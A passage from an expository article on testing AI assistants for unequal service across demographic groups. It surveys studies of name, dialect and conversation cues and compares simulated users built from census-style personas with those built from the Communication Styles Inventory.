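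The name study found no gap in quality and the shop study found a gap of 11 points, but both results could be true of the same assistant. In the name study, Eloundou and colleagues kept each message the same, which excluded any difference in how groups write. They list this as a limitation. In the shop study, Seshadri and colleagues let people write their own messages.

### When the cue changes the result

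If an assistant treated Black users, for example, in a consistent way, that treatment should appear with every cue that identifies a user as Black. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six cues and seven models from 2024 and 2025. Four of the cues gave either the user's name or the user's group, in either the system prompt (the instructions a product gives the model before the conversation starts) or the user's own message. The other two were earlier conversations, written either by real people from the group or by a language model.

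The researchers asked 1,666 questions covering eight kinds of task, including health advice, salaries and judging who was at fault in a personal dispute. For each cue to a user's group, they compared answers by age, gender and race on each kind of task, making 24 comparisons. Groups got significantly different answers in 1 of the 24 when a name appeared in the system prompt, in 9 when the model had a real person's earlier conversations, and in 20 when users stated their group themselves.

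Which groups differed also depended on the cue. Real conversations produced a difference in 9 comparisons, and at least one other cue produced exactly the same difference in only 2 of them. For example, the models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher to older users, but only when the age was explicit. Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model treats a statement such as "I am 60" as a request to tailor the answer.

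Real conversation histories are the most natural of the six cues, but the study used only five for each group and didn't control their topics. If one group's conversations happened to be about politics and another's about cooking, the topics alone could produce a significant difference between the groups.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, included a more recent model, GPT-5.2, and added dialect as a cue. They asked for health, salary and legal advice that should not depend on race or gender. For race, they compared names, explicit labels, earlier conversations, and a translation of the question into AAVE. In 8 of the 9 combinations of task and model, at least two cues gave clear results in opposite directions, one favouring Black users and another White users. Gender cues also conflicted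 in this way in 8 of 9 combinations. In roughly a third of cases, an auditor using one randomly chosen cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the racial gap. The gaps were often small. Even for the model that reacted most to dialect, average outcomes differed by no more than about 8%.

Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to guess the user's race. GPT-5.2 recognised a Black user 99.3% of the time from an explicit label, 9.7% from dialect and less than 2% from earlier conversations. A small open model, OLMo 2, never guessed that an AAVE speaker was Black, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of the other two models. It seems to have reacted to the wording without connecting it to race. A dialect test alone therefore can't show whether an assistant discriminates against Black people or merely handles some sentences badly, although the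 customer gets worse service either way.

Translation can also change what a request means. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reduces this risk by altering only the grammar and particles that mark a dialect and leaving the keywords alone, but the result may not sound like something a native speaker would write.

Given these findings, an evaluator needs several cues that agree before concluding that an assistant gives Black users lower salary advice. A test of one name supports only a narrower claim, such as that the assistant gave lower salary advice when the account name was Lakisha. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using cues that real users produce and reporting the result for each one, with the range, because a pooled average can hide opposite effects. A shop whose assistant has customers' names on file should test names, but it has little reason to test statements of race if its customers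 never make them. The evaluator should also run the requests without any cue, because some of what looks like unfairness to one group may be a general effect of extra text. In the study by Weeber and colleagues, adding any cue lowered accuracy on the personal disputes, by up to seven points.

### Reasons to report results by group

The simplest argument for a sociodemographic design is that it shows which demographic groups get worse service. If a shop learned only that its assistant fails customers with an indirect communication style, it would not know whether those customers are spread evenly across the population or are mostly pensioners. Campaigners and officials responsible for public services usually ask about demographic groups rather than communication styles.

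Britain's Equality Act 2010, which covers shops and public services as well as employers, protects characteristics such as age, race, sex and disability. It also prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a rule that applies to everyone puts one group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. Detecting that kind of disadvantage requires comparing outcomes between groups, so scores for talkative and terse users would help little. However, dialect and education are not protected characteristics in themselves, so a gap between dialects becomes a legal matter mainly when their speakers differ by race or nationality.

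Auditors already have methods for this kind of comparison. Eloundou and colleagues place their name test in the tradition of a 2004 experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with thousands of fictitious applications. Applications with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American hiring guidelines, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it falls below 80% of the most successful group's rate. The rule doesn't apply to customer service, but it gives a sense of scale for the shop study, where the success rate for AAVE speakers was 78% of the rate for SAE speakers.

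An outside auditor can't easily compare how an assistant serves different demographic groups without knowing who uses it. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that companies deploying an assistant should disclose information about their users and how the assistant adapts to them. It also argues that these companies should evaluate fairness themselves because they are closest to the people affected.

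Another advantage of recruiting people is that the evaluator doesn't have to guess in advance what will cause trouble. Seshadri and colleagues found that SAE and AAVE speakers wrote nearly the same number of words per message (12.6 and 12.4), took the same number of turns, and were about equally polite. An evaluator who varied only length and politeness would have had no reason to expect a gap of 11 points. A longer list of styles might have included whatever caused the gap, but only if the evaluator had thought of it.

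### Broad categories and varied people

The groups in these studies are very broad. "India, aged 18 to 34" covers several hundred million people, and the few dozen who took part were English speakers with an account on a recruitment website. The American comparison also combines race with dialect, because every SAE speaker was White and every AAVE speaker was Black. The study excluded people who said they mix the two dialects. The 11-point gap therefore can't show how well an assistant would serve a Black customer who writes standard English. Finer categories would help, and adding Black speakers of SAE would begin to separate race from dialect, but each new category needs its own participants.

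People within a group also differ, often by more than the groups do. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) placed real people's earlier conversations before questions about salaries, benefits, health, law and politics. They tested three open models, including the recent Qwen3.6 27B. Where groups received significantly different salary recommendations, the two most distant groups were on average only $360 apart, but two individual conversations could lead to recommendations $20,000 apart. The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice better than the user's demographic group did.

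That comparison exaggerates the contrast, since the most extreme pair among thousands of conversations will always be further apart than two averages. The study also used the same final question for everyone, so it does not measure the effect of how people phrase the request itself. It is still good evidence that a group label does little to predict the advice a particular person will get. Defenders of group reporting can reply that it was never meant to predict individual results. The dialect gap in the shop study was not small, and even a small average disadvantage can matter when it affects millions of people in the same direction.

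### Small samples where groups overlap

Some problems affect mainly people who belong to two groups at once, such as older AAVE speakers. Finding these problems requires enough people in every combination of groups. Two sexes, three age bands, four ethnic groups and two levels of education make 48 combinations, so having 40 people in each would require 1,920 participants. Seshadri and colleagues crossed only dialect and age, and still had only 22 people in the group that did worst.

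Cue tests avoid the problem of recruiting participants, but the number of combinations still multiplies with each added characteristic. Weeber and colleagues generated more than 10 million answers and still varied only one characteristic at a time, because testing every combination would have taken too much computing. Evaluators can instead choose a few combinations in advance. Eloundou and colleagues, for example, compared male and female names within each racial group and found harmful gender stereotypes most often with White-sounding names and least often with Asian-sounding ones. An evaluator with a limited budget can use complaints or earlier research to decide which combinations to test.

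### Gaps without an explanation

Measuring a gap between groups doesn't identify its cause. The 11-point gap in the shop study could come from grammar that the assistant misread, details that customers left out, unfamiliarity with this kind of task, or a reaction to perceived race. Each would need a different remedy. Language is an obvious way for group membership to affect outcomes, but the study didn't vary it separately from everything else.

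Supporters of the design can fairly say that a problem has to be found before it can be explained, and that even a partial explanation helps a company know where to look. τ-bench's policy requires the customer to confirm every change, so the next step after finding so many errors involving wrong details would be to read the failed conversations and check whether the assistant skipped the confirmation or the customer agreed to the wrong thing. The 45 conversations that Seshadri and colleagues read are too few to answer that for each dialect, but a few hundred might be enough.

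## Giving a simulated user a demographic description

Seshadri and colleagues struggled to recruit older AAVE speakers for their shop study. A language model could simulate thousands of them in an afternoon, but only if telling it to be a 60-year-old AAVE speaker is enough to make it talk like one.

The evaluator usually samples attributes such as age, sex, education, occupation and home state from census-like data. A program or a language model turns these into a persona, which the simulated user receives along with a task, such as returning a kettle. The simulated user then has to infer how such a person would talk.

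### From the census to a persona

The attributes have to fit together. A program that draws each one separately will produce impossible people. Meyer and Corneil, in *Designing Nemotron-Personas*, give the example of a three-year-old surgeon who has been married for 30 years. Ordinary census tables don't help much because each combines only a few attributes. *PERSONA* (2024) instead used individual survey records from the Census Bureau to create simulated Americans for testing how well models serve people with different preferences. Even then, GPT-4 rejected about 8.5% of the profiles as inconsistent.

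NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) is a free, ready-made dataset of fictional Americans in more than 560 occupations. The collection it belongs to, *Nemotron-Personas*, lists it as having a million rows and six million personas, presumably because each row describes the same person several times. According to *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes the software behind the collection, other developers have used these personas for training, safety testing and evaluation.

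Meyer and Corneil of NVIDIA describe how a record is generated. A program draws five personality scores, for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and replaces each with a stock sentence such as "Generally reserved". A statistical model based on official data draws age, sex, education, marital status, occupation and place, so that they occur together as they do in the real population. A language model uses all this to write the person's cultural background, skills, ambitions and hobbies. A final step produces nine short descriptions, which cover work, money, health, sport, the arts, travel and food, plus a one-sentence and a one-paragraph summary.

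None of the nine describes how the person writes or talks. Meyer and Corneil nevertheless say that when a model plays a user with one of these personas, the user's goals, communication style and frustrations "all flow from their underlying attributes". They give no measurements to support this.

This inference from label to behaviour is the weak step. Census data can show how many retired engineers live in Ohio, but not how they ask for refunds, so the language model has to rely on whatever it associates with retired engineers. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), which simulated users of a personal assistant with 1,000 adults from the NVIDIA dataset, relied on their attributes to shape both their language and their daily routines. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026) prompts the model to use language appropriate to the user's background, but leaves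 the model to determine what is appropriate.

The dataset could match official figures perfectly and still produce simulated 60-year-olds who don't talk like real ones. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) compares the Korean version with government statistics on sex, age and province, and calls this the most elementary check of quality.

### How well models predict a group's ratings

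Most tests of the weak step use texts that people have already rated, for example for offensiveness, where each rater's age, sex, race or education is known. Researchers ask a model how a person with that profile would rate the same text, a technique called sociodemographic prompting.

In *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested prompts containing demographic profiles with 17 models on seven sets of texts. Adding a profile changed many answers, in one extreme case more than 80% of them, and raised accuracy by up to 8 points. But paraphrasing the instruction while leaving the profile unchanged also altered up to 35% of a model's answers. Prompts without a profile were similarly sensitive to paraphrasing, and the choice of model mattered more than the profile. Those models are now obsolete, but the check is still worth copying. If a 25-year-old and a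 60-year-old simulated user seem to differ, the evaluator should check whether the difference remains when the persona is reworded.

To see how much a model could predict from a persona, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, calculated how much of the variance in ten sets of human ratings the raters' recorded characteristics could explain. These characteristics explained under 10% in nine sets and 10.6% in the tenth. By comparison, demographics, attitudes and habits together explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election. Persona prompts worked best on survey questions where the real characteristics mattered most. In most of the rating tasks, those characteristics explained little, and the prompts helped only slightly.

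A group can be at a serious disadvantage even when group membership explains only a small share of the variance. The 11-point dialect gap in the shop study corresponds to only about 1% of the variance in whether a conversation succeeded, because outcomes varied so much within each group. But the small shares do imply that faithful simulated users from different groups should overlap heavily. If every simulated 60-year-old is noticeably different from every simulated 25-year-old, the simulation is probably wrong.

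Later studies looked at which groups the profiles help. Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, had nine models rate politeness and offensiveness. Without a profile, most models' ratings were closer to those of White raters than to those of Black or Asian raters. Naming the group in the question sometimes made this worse and didn't reliably correct it. For instance, it helped GPT-3.5 predict how offensive Black raters would find a text, but made no difference for GPT-4.

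The most detailed results come from *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026), which used 23 open models and 43,402 ratings by 971 people. It compared the spread of a model's predicted ratings with the spread of the group's real ones, first without a demographic profile and then with one. For the 12 models that had been through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, the profile made almost no difference on average. However, the match improved for some groups, including White raters and men, and worsened for others, including Black raters, Asian raters and women. It worsened most for ratings of offensiveness, and most for Black women.

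Occhipinti and colleagues also compared how far each group's ratings really differ from the overall mean with how far the profile moved the instruction-tuned models. These are some of the results, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Group and task | Real difference | Shift caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| White raters, offensiveness | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black raters, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
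| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian raters, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Black raters, politeness | +0.028 | +0.003 |

The models got the first difference roughly right and overestimated the second by about half. They also predicted a difference for women that did not exist, reversed the one for Asian raters and almost missed the last. The real differences are small and uncertain, and none of the models is among today's strongest. Among the models tested, which ranged from 4 to 70 billion parameters, larger ones predicted ratings better overall but gained no more from a profile than smaller ones.

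Eleven of the models were also available without instruction tuning, and in that form a profile helped with every group. This is of limited use to an evaluator because a simulated user has to follow instructions. It is more useful to check fidelity separately for each group, since the average can look good even when the persona lowers fidelity for some groups.

### Does this carry over to conversation?

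All these studies concern opinions and ratings, but a simulated customer with a broken kettle has to decide how much to write, when to mention the order number and when to give up. The errors might matter less in a conversation, because the customer's task determines much of what they say. They might also matter more, because any message could contain a stereotype and the assistant's reply may encourage it. The rating studies can't show which is true, but they do give good reason to doubt that a model's associations with a group are accurate, and the model brings the same associations to a conversation.

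Choices are somewhat closer to behaviour than ratings are. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that changing one trait of a simulated user, such as appetite for risk, also changed unrelated choices, such as the colour of a phone case. Adding that the user had no colour preference often failed to prevent this. Across five open models, the probability of choosing a given option still moved by more than 15 percentage points in 38% to 76% of test scenarios. Stating a definite preference cut that share to under 4%.

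Risk appetite is not a demographic attribute, but the same problem could easily confound a comparison between age groups. Telling a simulated user that it is 64 may also make it less patient or less well informed, and adding that the customer is neither patient nor impatient may not prevent this. Specifying how patient the customer is would probably work better, although Ren and colleagues found that such statements sometimes weakened the trait they had meant to vary. Asking the simulated user about itself cannot replace observing its behaviour, because models accurately reported having no colour preference while their choices continued to shift.

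*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that uses whole conversations to measure whether assistants encourage users to become emotionally attached to them. Claude Sonnet 4 played four characters: Jamie, a 22-year-old computer-science student; Sofia, a 34-year-old office manager who writes fiction; Priya, a 41-year-old lawyer; and Ray, a 58-year-old widowed engineer. Each character talked to eight assistants under five conditions, which differed in the kind of attachment the user showed, if any. Five repetitions of each combination produced 800 conversations of up to 12 turns, and a language model scored each of the assistant's replies.

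The four characters accounted for 3.1% of the random-effect variance in the overall score. Random-effect variance is what remains after the statistical model has accounted for the assistant, the condition and their combination, which together explained 43% of all the variance. Of the remainder, 18.0% was variation between individual conversations and 78.9% was variation between replies within a conversation. The last figure is high partly because the user keeps increasing the pressure in four of the five conditions, so early and late replies are bound to differ. An evaluator who wants to know whether the user affects a conversation's overall score can ignore the variation within conversations. The characters then account for 3.1 of the remaining 21.1 percentage points, or about 15%.

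Singh and colleagues decided in advance to call the effect of character negligible only if its standard deviation was less than 15% of the standard deviation within conversations. It was 19.8% for the overall score and between 23.7% and 25.8% for the three component scores, so they describe character as a minor source of variation and don't claim that it has no influence. The estimate is also very rough because the study used only four characters. Even if it had measured each character's average perfectly, the variance among users in general could plausibly be anywhere from a third of the estimate to 14 times the estimate.

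The statistical model also has no term for user-by-assistant interaction, so it can't show whether Ray fares worse than Jamie with some assistants and better with others. Any such difference is included in the 18.0%. The characters' ages, sexes, lives, writing styles and topics all change together, so the study can't isolate the effect of being 58. Jamie writes in casual lower case and opens with a homework question, while Ray is formal and opens with small talk about a tablet that his daughter set up. Sofia is wordy, and Priya is analytical. The instructions to keep escalating probably also made the four more alike than they would have been on an ordinary task.

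### Caricature and no effect

A demographic description can fail in two opposite ways. One is by producing a caricature. Suppose the persona for the kettle customer describes a woman of 64. The simulated customer apologises for being hopeless with computers, mentions her grandchildren and needs everything explained twice, and so does every other 64-year-old in the test. If the assistant scores badly with these customers, the evaluator has measured how well it handles a stereotype.

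At the other extreme, the description doesn't change what the simulated user writes. The 64-year-old and the 25-year-old both write, "Hi, my kettle isn't working. Could you please help me get a refund?" The evaluator finds no gap and may conclude that the assistant serves both age groups equally well, even though the two simulated users were effectively the same.

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, developed ways to detect caricature in text. They told five open models to write self-descriptions and social-media profiles as members of 15 groups, each a combination of gender with race or ethnicity. They then counted the words that were unusually common for a group compared with White or male personas, and measured how much the texts within a group varied. Texts for nonbinary, Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas tended to contain more of these words and vary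 less. Although all the prompts were in English, up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas were in another language, compared with at most 0.8% for any other racial or ethnic group. A self-description is likely to mention identity, so the problem may be milder when the simulated user is asking for a refund. But the same signs can appear in refund transcripts, for example if the customers in one group all repeat a few phrases or switch to Spanish without being told to.

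An evaluator can check whether a description has any effect by deleting names and stated facts from the transcripts and asking readers, or a simple classifier, to guess each customer's group. If they do no better than chance, the description had no detectable effect. If they are nearly always right, the simulated customers are probably caricatures, because real groups overlap. A result in between is consistent with a faithful simulation, but confirming that would require transcripts from real customers.

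One conversation can have both problems. The 64-year-old might mention her grandchildren in every message but give her order number as promptly as everyone else. She sounds like a caricature but is no harder to serve than a customer without a persona, so an assistant's score with her would be a poor measure of how well it serves older people.

### What can be said for demographic personas

Much of the criticism applies to bare labels, and there are less crude ways to describe someone. Lutz and colleagues compared nine prompt formats. Some addressed the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), some told it to think of such a person, and some put the facts into a short interview. The identity came either from labels or from a name such as Ms. Garcia. Interviews and names led to less stereotyped self-descriptions and brought survey answers closer to those of real people. Only the simulated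 user needs to receive the name, so this is different from showing it to the assistant. One possible explanation for the improvement is that the model reacts less to subtler cues, so any wrong associations it has with a group do less harm. In that case, the simulated user may behave more like one given no description than like a real member of the group.

The strongest argument for demographic personas is that evaluators can weight them to match a real population. If a fifth of a shop's customers are over 60, a fifth of the simulated customers can be too, and the average score then represents the shop's customers as a whole. Communication styles have no such weights, because no census counts how many people are blunt or long-winded. Sampling can also serve other purposes. Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran twelve simulations for companies, described in *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*.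 They used real population proportions in some cases, equal groups for comparisons, and extra members of rare or vulnerable groups when those groups mattered most.

Weights have to match the people who will use the product, though, and a shop's customers are rarely a cross-section of the United States. In a 2025 review of 63 peer-reviewed studies with simulated personas, Batzner, Stocker and Tang found that only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative. Many didn't clearly specify their target population. Batzner and colleagues propose a checklist for researchers that includes stating this population, sampling to match it and basing personas on real data. Even with perfect weights, the average will misrepresent a shop's customers if, for example, simulated 60-year-olds behave unlike real ones.

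A richer biography might give the model more information than a label does. But if a language model also writes the biography, it may draw the added details from the same associations. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* that the improvised methods now used to generate personas lead to systematic biases in later results.

Zhu and colleagues show that detailed personas at least affect simulated responses. In one of their cases, simulated specialists such as pharmacists and molecular pathologists reviewed the same patient record. The association between profession and what a specialist would check first was 0.93, where 1 means that profession completely determines the choice. Without the personas it fell to 0.06, which is unsurprising if the model was no longer told which specialist it was simulating. The 0.93 is also suspect, since real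 pharmacists are unlikely to agree that closely. Zhu and colleagues treat such results as hypotheses to test on people, not as predictions.

Another of their cases avoids the weak step because each persona specified how forthcoming the driver was, so the model playing the driver didn't have to guess this from the driver's age or job. They made two versions of each of 50 simulated drivers, with the same background and travel priorities. One version volunteered its preferences to the car's assistant, and the other revealed them only when asked. When the drivers wanted to cancel a stop on their route, the assistant satisfied the forthcoming version's preferences 18 to 44 percentage points more often, depending on which model played the driver.

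## Describing users by a communication-style inventory

Besides how forthcoming a simulated user is, an evaluator could specify many other habits, such as joking, apologising or giving orders, and so needs a principle for choosing among them. The Communication Styles Inventory (CSI) is a ready-made list of six dimensions, developed from people's descriptions of themselves.

### From 1,581 words to six dimensions

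In 2009, the psychologist Reinout de Vries and four colleagues published a study based on an idea from personality research, that a language will have words for the differences between people that matter to its speakers. They had 441 respondents rate themselves on 744 adjectives and 837 verbs that describe ways of communicating. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of answers that rise and fall together. If people who say they chatter also tend to say they joke, for example, the method puts both words on the same dimension. They found seven dimensions: preciseness, reflectiveness, expressiveness, supportiveness, emotionality, niceness and threateningness.

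De Vries and colleagues presented the questionnaire in *The Communication Styles Inventory (CSI)* (2013). It has six dimensions, three of which kept their names from the earlier study. Judging by their content, verbal aggressiveness combines threateningness with a lack of supportiveness, and questioningness resembles reflectiveness. Impression manipulativeness has no obvious counterpart among the earlier seven dimensions, so the questionnaire's dimensions only partly match those from the word ratings.

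Each dimension has four narrower parts, called facets, which the middle column of the table describes in plain words. The messages are invented, and all come from a customer with the broken kettle.

| Dimension | What a high scorer does | Message to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Expressiveness | Talks a lot, leads the conversation, jokes, is informal | "Hiya! Your kettle makes a lovely ornament but it won't heat a drop. Cold tea since Sunday, my neighbours are in stitches. Any chance of the money back on my card?" |
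| Preciseness | Is structured, thoughtful, concise and sticks to what matters | "The kettle does not heat. I would like a refund to my card." |
| Verbal aggressiveness | Gets angry, gives orders, belittles people, withholds support | "Your kettle is junk. It doesn't even heat up. Put the money back on my card, and try not to mess that up too." |
| Questioningness | Asks probing questions, argues, philosophises, says unconventional things | "My kettle doesn't heat up and I want the money back on my card. Why do shops sell things nobody has tested?" |
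| Emotionality | Shows sentiment, worry and tension, takes criticism badly | "I'm so upset. The kettle won't heat up and I'm scared I won't get the money back on my card. Please don't say I broke it." |
| Impression manipulativeness | Flatters, uses charm, hides thoughts and information | "You're easily the most helpful shop I've ever dealt with. I'm sure someone as clever as you can get the money for this dud kettle back on my card." |

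### How well the scales work

The full questionnaire has 96 statements, four per facet and 16 per dimension. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). *Psychometric Properties and a Preliminary Validation Study of the Italian Brief Version* (Diotaiuti, Valente and colleagues, 2020) reports that the reliabilities of the original scales ranged from 0.82 to 0.88 among non-students and from 0.83 to 0.87 among students. Reliability is how consistently people answer the statements in one scale, with a maximum of 1.

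These are good figures, but they depend partly on the number of statements. For a scale with k statements and an average correlation of r between any two of them,

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With 16 statements, a reliability of 0.85 requires an average correlation between statements of only about 0.26. Someone who agrees with one statement about expressiveness is therefore only somewhat more likely than others to agree with another. A simulated user who shows only one behaviour from the list, such as writing long messages, represents the dimension poorly.

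Diotaiuti and colleagues also published correlations between three of the scales, based on a short version of the inventory that 518 Italians completed. Expressiveness correlated 0.20 with impression manipulativeness and 0.15 with emotionality, while impression manipulativeness and emotionality correlated 0.05 with each other. Knowing that a customer is expressive therefore tells you little about how they would score on the other two scales. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 28% of people would be above average on both expressiveness and impression manipulativeness, compared with 25% if the two were unrelated.

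De Vries and colleagues found medium to strong associations between the styles and personality traits, as measured by two standard questionnaires, the HEXACO and the NEO. Zheltukhina, Kislitsyna and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptation of communication styles inventory to Russian context*, summarise a study of university students in which extraverts scored higher on expressiveness, people prone to anxiety on emotionality, and people open to new experiences on questioningness.

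One Italian result fits less well, because a personality scale for impression management correlated 0.50 with expressiveness but only 0.28 with impression manipulativeness, the dimension with the most similar name. Evaluators should read a scale's statements before relying on its title.

### From a trait to an instruction

It is safer to base a simulated user's instructions on the questionnaire's statements than on its trait scores. If the instructions say "You score high on expressiveness," the model has to guess how such a person writes. Demographic personas have the same weakness on a larger scale. The statement "I always have a lot to say" could instead become instructions to write at least four sentences and include details the shop doesn't need. "I often determine the direction of a conversation" could become an instruction to sometimes answer the assistant's question with another question.

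Harfi and colleagues wrote behavioural directives of this kind for ProactBench and added length limits of 5 to 25 words for terse users and 40 to 100 for chatty ones. One of their chatty, questioning users asks what goes into a design review and hopes to finish the outline "before I caffeinate myself into chaos". This user is easy to recognise as chatty but not as questioning, because the only question in the published excerpt is the request itself, which any user would have to ask.

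Length limits also make dimensions harder to separate. In the CSI, talkativeness belongs to expressiveness and conciseness belongs to preciseness. A person can score high on both, perhaps by speaking often and briefly, but a simulated user who must write 40 words every time has less room to be concise. If long messages then confuse the assistant, the evaluator can't tell whether high expressiveness or low preciseness caused the confusion.

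A short message also has room for fewer facts, so Harfi and colleagues planned each conversation to have terse users reveal their circumstances more slowly. This is realistic, but an assistant may then do worse with terse users because it has less information at each point, not because of their tone. In the kettle shop example, an evaluator interested only in tone should decide in advance which facts the first message contains and have every customer include them.

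### Present or absent

A score on a CSI scale can be anywhere from 16 to 80. Harfi and colleagues reduced each dimension to present or absent, which keeps the number of combinations manageable (they used 24) but leaves out people with middling scores. If scores are normally distributed, 38% of people are within half a standard deviation of the average, and neither "terse" nor "chatty" describes them well.

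Testing only two levels can also make differences look larger than most customers would experience. Suppose the chatty persona is 1.5 standard deviations above average, the terse one is 1.5 below, and the assistant completes 12 fewer refunds per 100 for the chatty persona. Two people picked at random differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, so if the effect grows evenly along the scale, the typical difference between two customers would be about 4.5 refunds per 100. The evaluator can't do this calculation with confidence, though, because the CSI has no word counts to show where a 40-word message belongs on the scale.

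The effect of message length may not grow evenly, either. An assistant might do best with customers who write two or three sentences, and mishandle some refunds about equally often for curt and long-winded customers. Testing only the two extremes would then show no difference, and length would seem not to matter. Adding a middle level would reveal the problem.

Researchers also need to decide what "absent" means. A low score on verbal aggressiveness could describe someone who is actively kind or just neutral. Leaving aggression out of the instruction is a third case, because the simulated user will then fall back on its usual manner, which was much more polite than that of real people in the shop study by Seshadri and colleagues. The instruction for each level should therefore describe what the user does.

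Even with real respondents, the boundary between levels is somewhat arbitrary. The Italian short version has six statements per scale, so scores range from 6 to 30. For emotionality, Diotaiuti and colleagues set separate cut-offs for men and women, and a score of 21 is high for a man but medium for a woman. An instruction to be "highly emotional" doesn't specify which cut-off the model should use.

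### Why use an inventory at all?

The CSI describes behaviour that other people can observe. De Vries and colleagues deliberately left out private thoughts and feelings about communication, and found that the scales measure something different from these. This suits an evaluation, since an assistant can only respond to what the user does. There is also evidence that behaviour on the list affects how assistants perform. In PersonaChatBench, the order of some leading models reversed when customers wanted to know the reason for a decision, which is one part of questioningness.

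With the list, the evaluator doesn't have to think of every relevant style. Someone writing difficult customers from scratch would probably include a rude one and a rambling one, but might forget the flatterer, who could be the most likely to talk an assistant into an exception the policy forbids. A published list also makes it harder to pick styles that suit a favoured product.

The evaluator also doesn't have to infer communication style from group membership, which is a poor guide even where groups differ. In the Italian sample, the largest sex difference was in emotionality, where women scored 2.6 points higher on average, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Even with that gap, a randomly chosen man would score higher than a randomly chosen woman roughly a third of the time. The differences on the other two scales were much smaller.

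However, words for communication describe what people notice in each other, and other things may cause more problems for an assistant. No CSI dimension covers spelling mistakes, dialect, or a customer who changes the request halfway through. A test that varied all six dimensions might therefore have missed the dialect gap in the shop study.

### Problems with the questionnaire

The evidence for the CSI comes mostly from people describing themselves. One statement is "When I worry, everybody notices", but respondents are badly placed to judge what others notice. People who conceal things also have a reason not to admit it on a questionnaire. The links between the CSI and personality may look stronger than they are, because the same person fills in both questionnaires and may give too flattering a picture on each.

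The inventory's reliance on self-report matters less for simulated users than for job applicants, because an evaluator who instructs a simulated customer to flatter the assistant doesn't need an accurate measurement of anyone's tendency to flatter. Self-report could still have affected which behaviours were grouped together, so the six dimensions are best seen as one useful way to organise behaviour, and other researchers might reasonably choose another.

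Researchers have mainly used the CSI to study how people talk to each other, often at work. For example, *Examining the Moderating Effects of Work Unit Size and Task Analyzability* (2021) applies it to managers. Its hypothesis is that managers with a questioning style get on better with their staff and aggressive managers get on worse. A customer has a different relationship with a shop's chatbot and may see little reason to charm it. Still, participants in the shop study said "please" and "thank you" to the assistant, so people keep some of their social habits.

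#### Does it work in other countries?

The Italian translation of the CSI has three dimensions instead of the original six. Diotaiuti and colleagues analysed answers from 1,044 Italians, and the 96 statements seemed to form four groups. A version with four dimensions didn't fit the data well, so they settled on 18 statements measuring impression manipulativeness, emotionality and expressiveness. Their wish for a short questionnaire explains some of the reduction, but some statements also moved between dimensions. Those about inquisitiveness, originally part of questioningness, joined expressiveness.

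Zheltukhina and colleagues gave the CSI to 407 students in Russia and found eight dimensions. They kept only 59 of the statements, none of them from the emotionality scale. Statements about failing to support others formed their own dimension, separate from the rest of verbal aggressiveness. They conclude that the inventory is suitable for universal use, which is hard to reconcile with the loss of the emotionality dimension. Their method may partly explain this loss, because they discarded every statement that was not closely tied to a single dimension, using a stricter threshold than the Italian study did in its early stages.

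An evaluator can still instruct a simulated Russian customer to sound worried. But the translation studies undermine the claim that the same six dimensions cover the important differences everywhere, and what counts as aggressive or informal probably varies too. If an assistant serves several countries, the evaluator should have local readers check the instructions and the resulting messages.

#### Styles that leave no trace in writing

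All six emotionality statements in the Italian short version concern feelings that other people can detect, such as being "visibly hurt" by criticism. In a text chat, nobody can see these feelings unless the customer writes them down, so a simulated customer with high emotionality will have to state feelings that a real one might show only by tone of voice or expression. Impression manipulativeness is even harder to convey in text. One of its statements is about putting on a seductive voice, insincere praise looks the same as sincere praise, and readers can't detect successful concealment.

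An evaluator testing a text chat should limit the inventory to behaviours that a reader could identify in a transcript, because the assistant can't react to a trait that leaves no trace in the text. Leaving out such traits does matter for assistants that people speak to, because a voice can convey worry or irritation that the words don't.

#### How common is each style?

Questionnaire scores show where a person stands relative to other respondents, not how many customers write hostile messages to a shop, so they don't give an evaluator percentages for weighting the styles. In the Italian sample, the average for impression manipulativeness was 14.4, below the scale's midpoint of 18, while the averages for emotionality and expressiveness were about 20. Flattery and charm may be less common than showing emotion, or people may be less willing to admit to them.

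A shop could estimate the percentages by having readers label a random sample of its real conversations. It could also ask some customers to fill in the 18-statement version, but that version covers only half the dimensions, and the customers who agree may be unusually talkative. Without such data, reporting a score for each style is better than averaging the scores as if the styles were equally common.

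### Do people keep the same style with an assistant?

Diotaiuti and colleagues describe a communication style as relatively stable because it follows from personality. *Building boundary-crossers in clinical-translational research* (2025) instead treats styles as flexible patterns that people adjust to the listener and the occasion.

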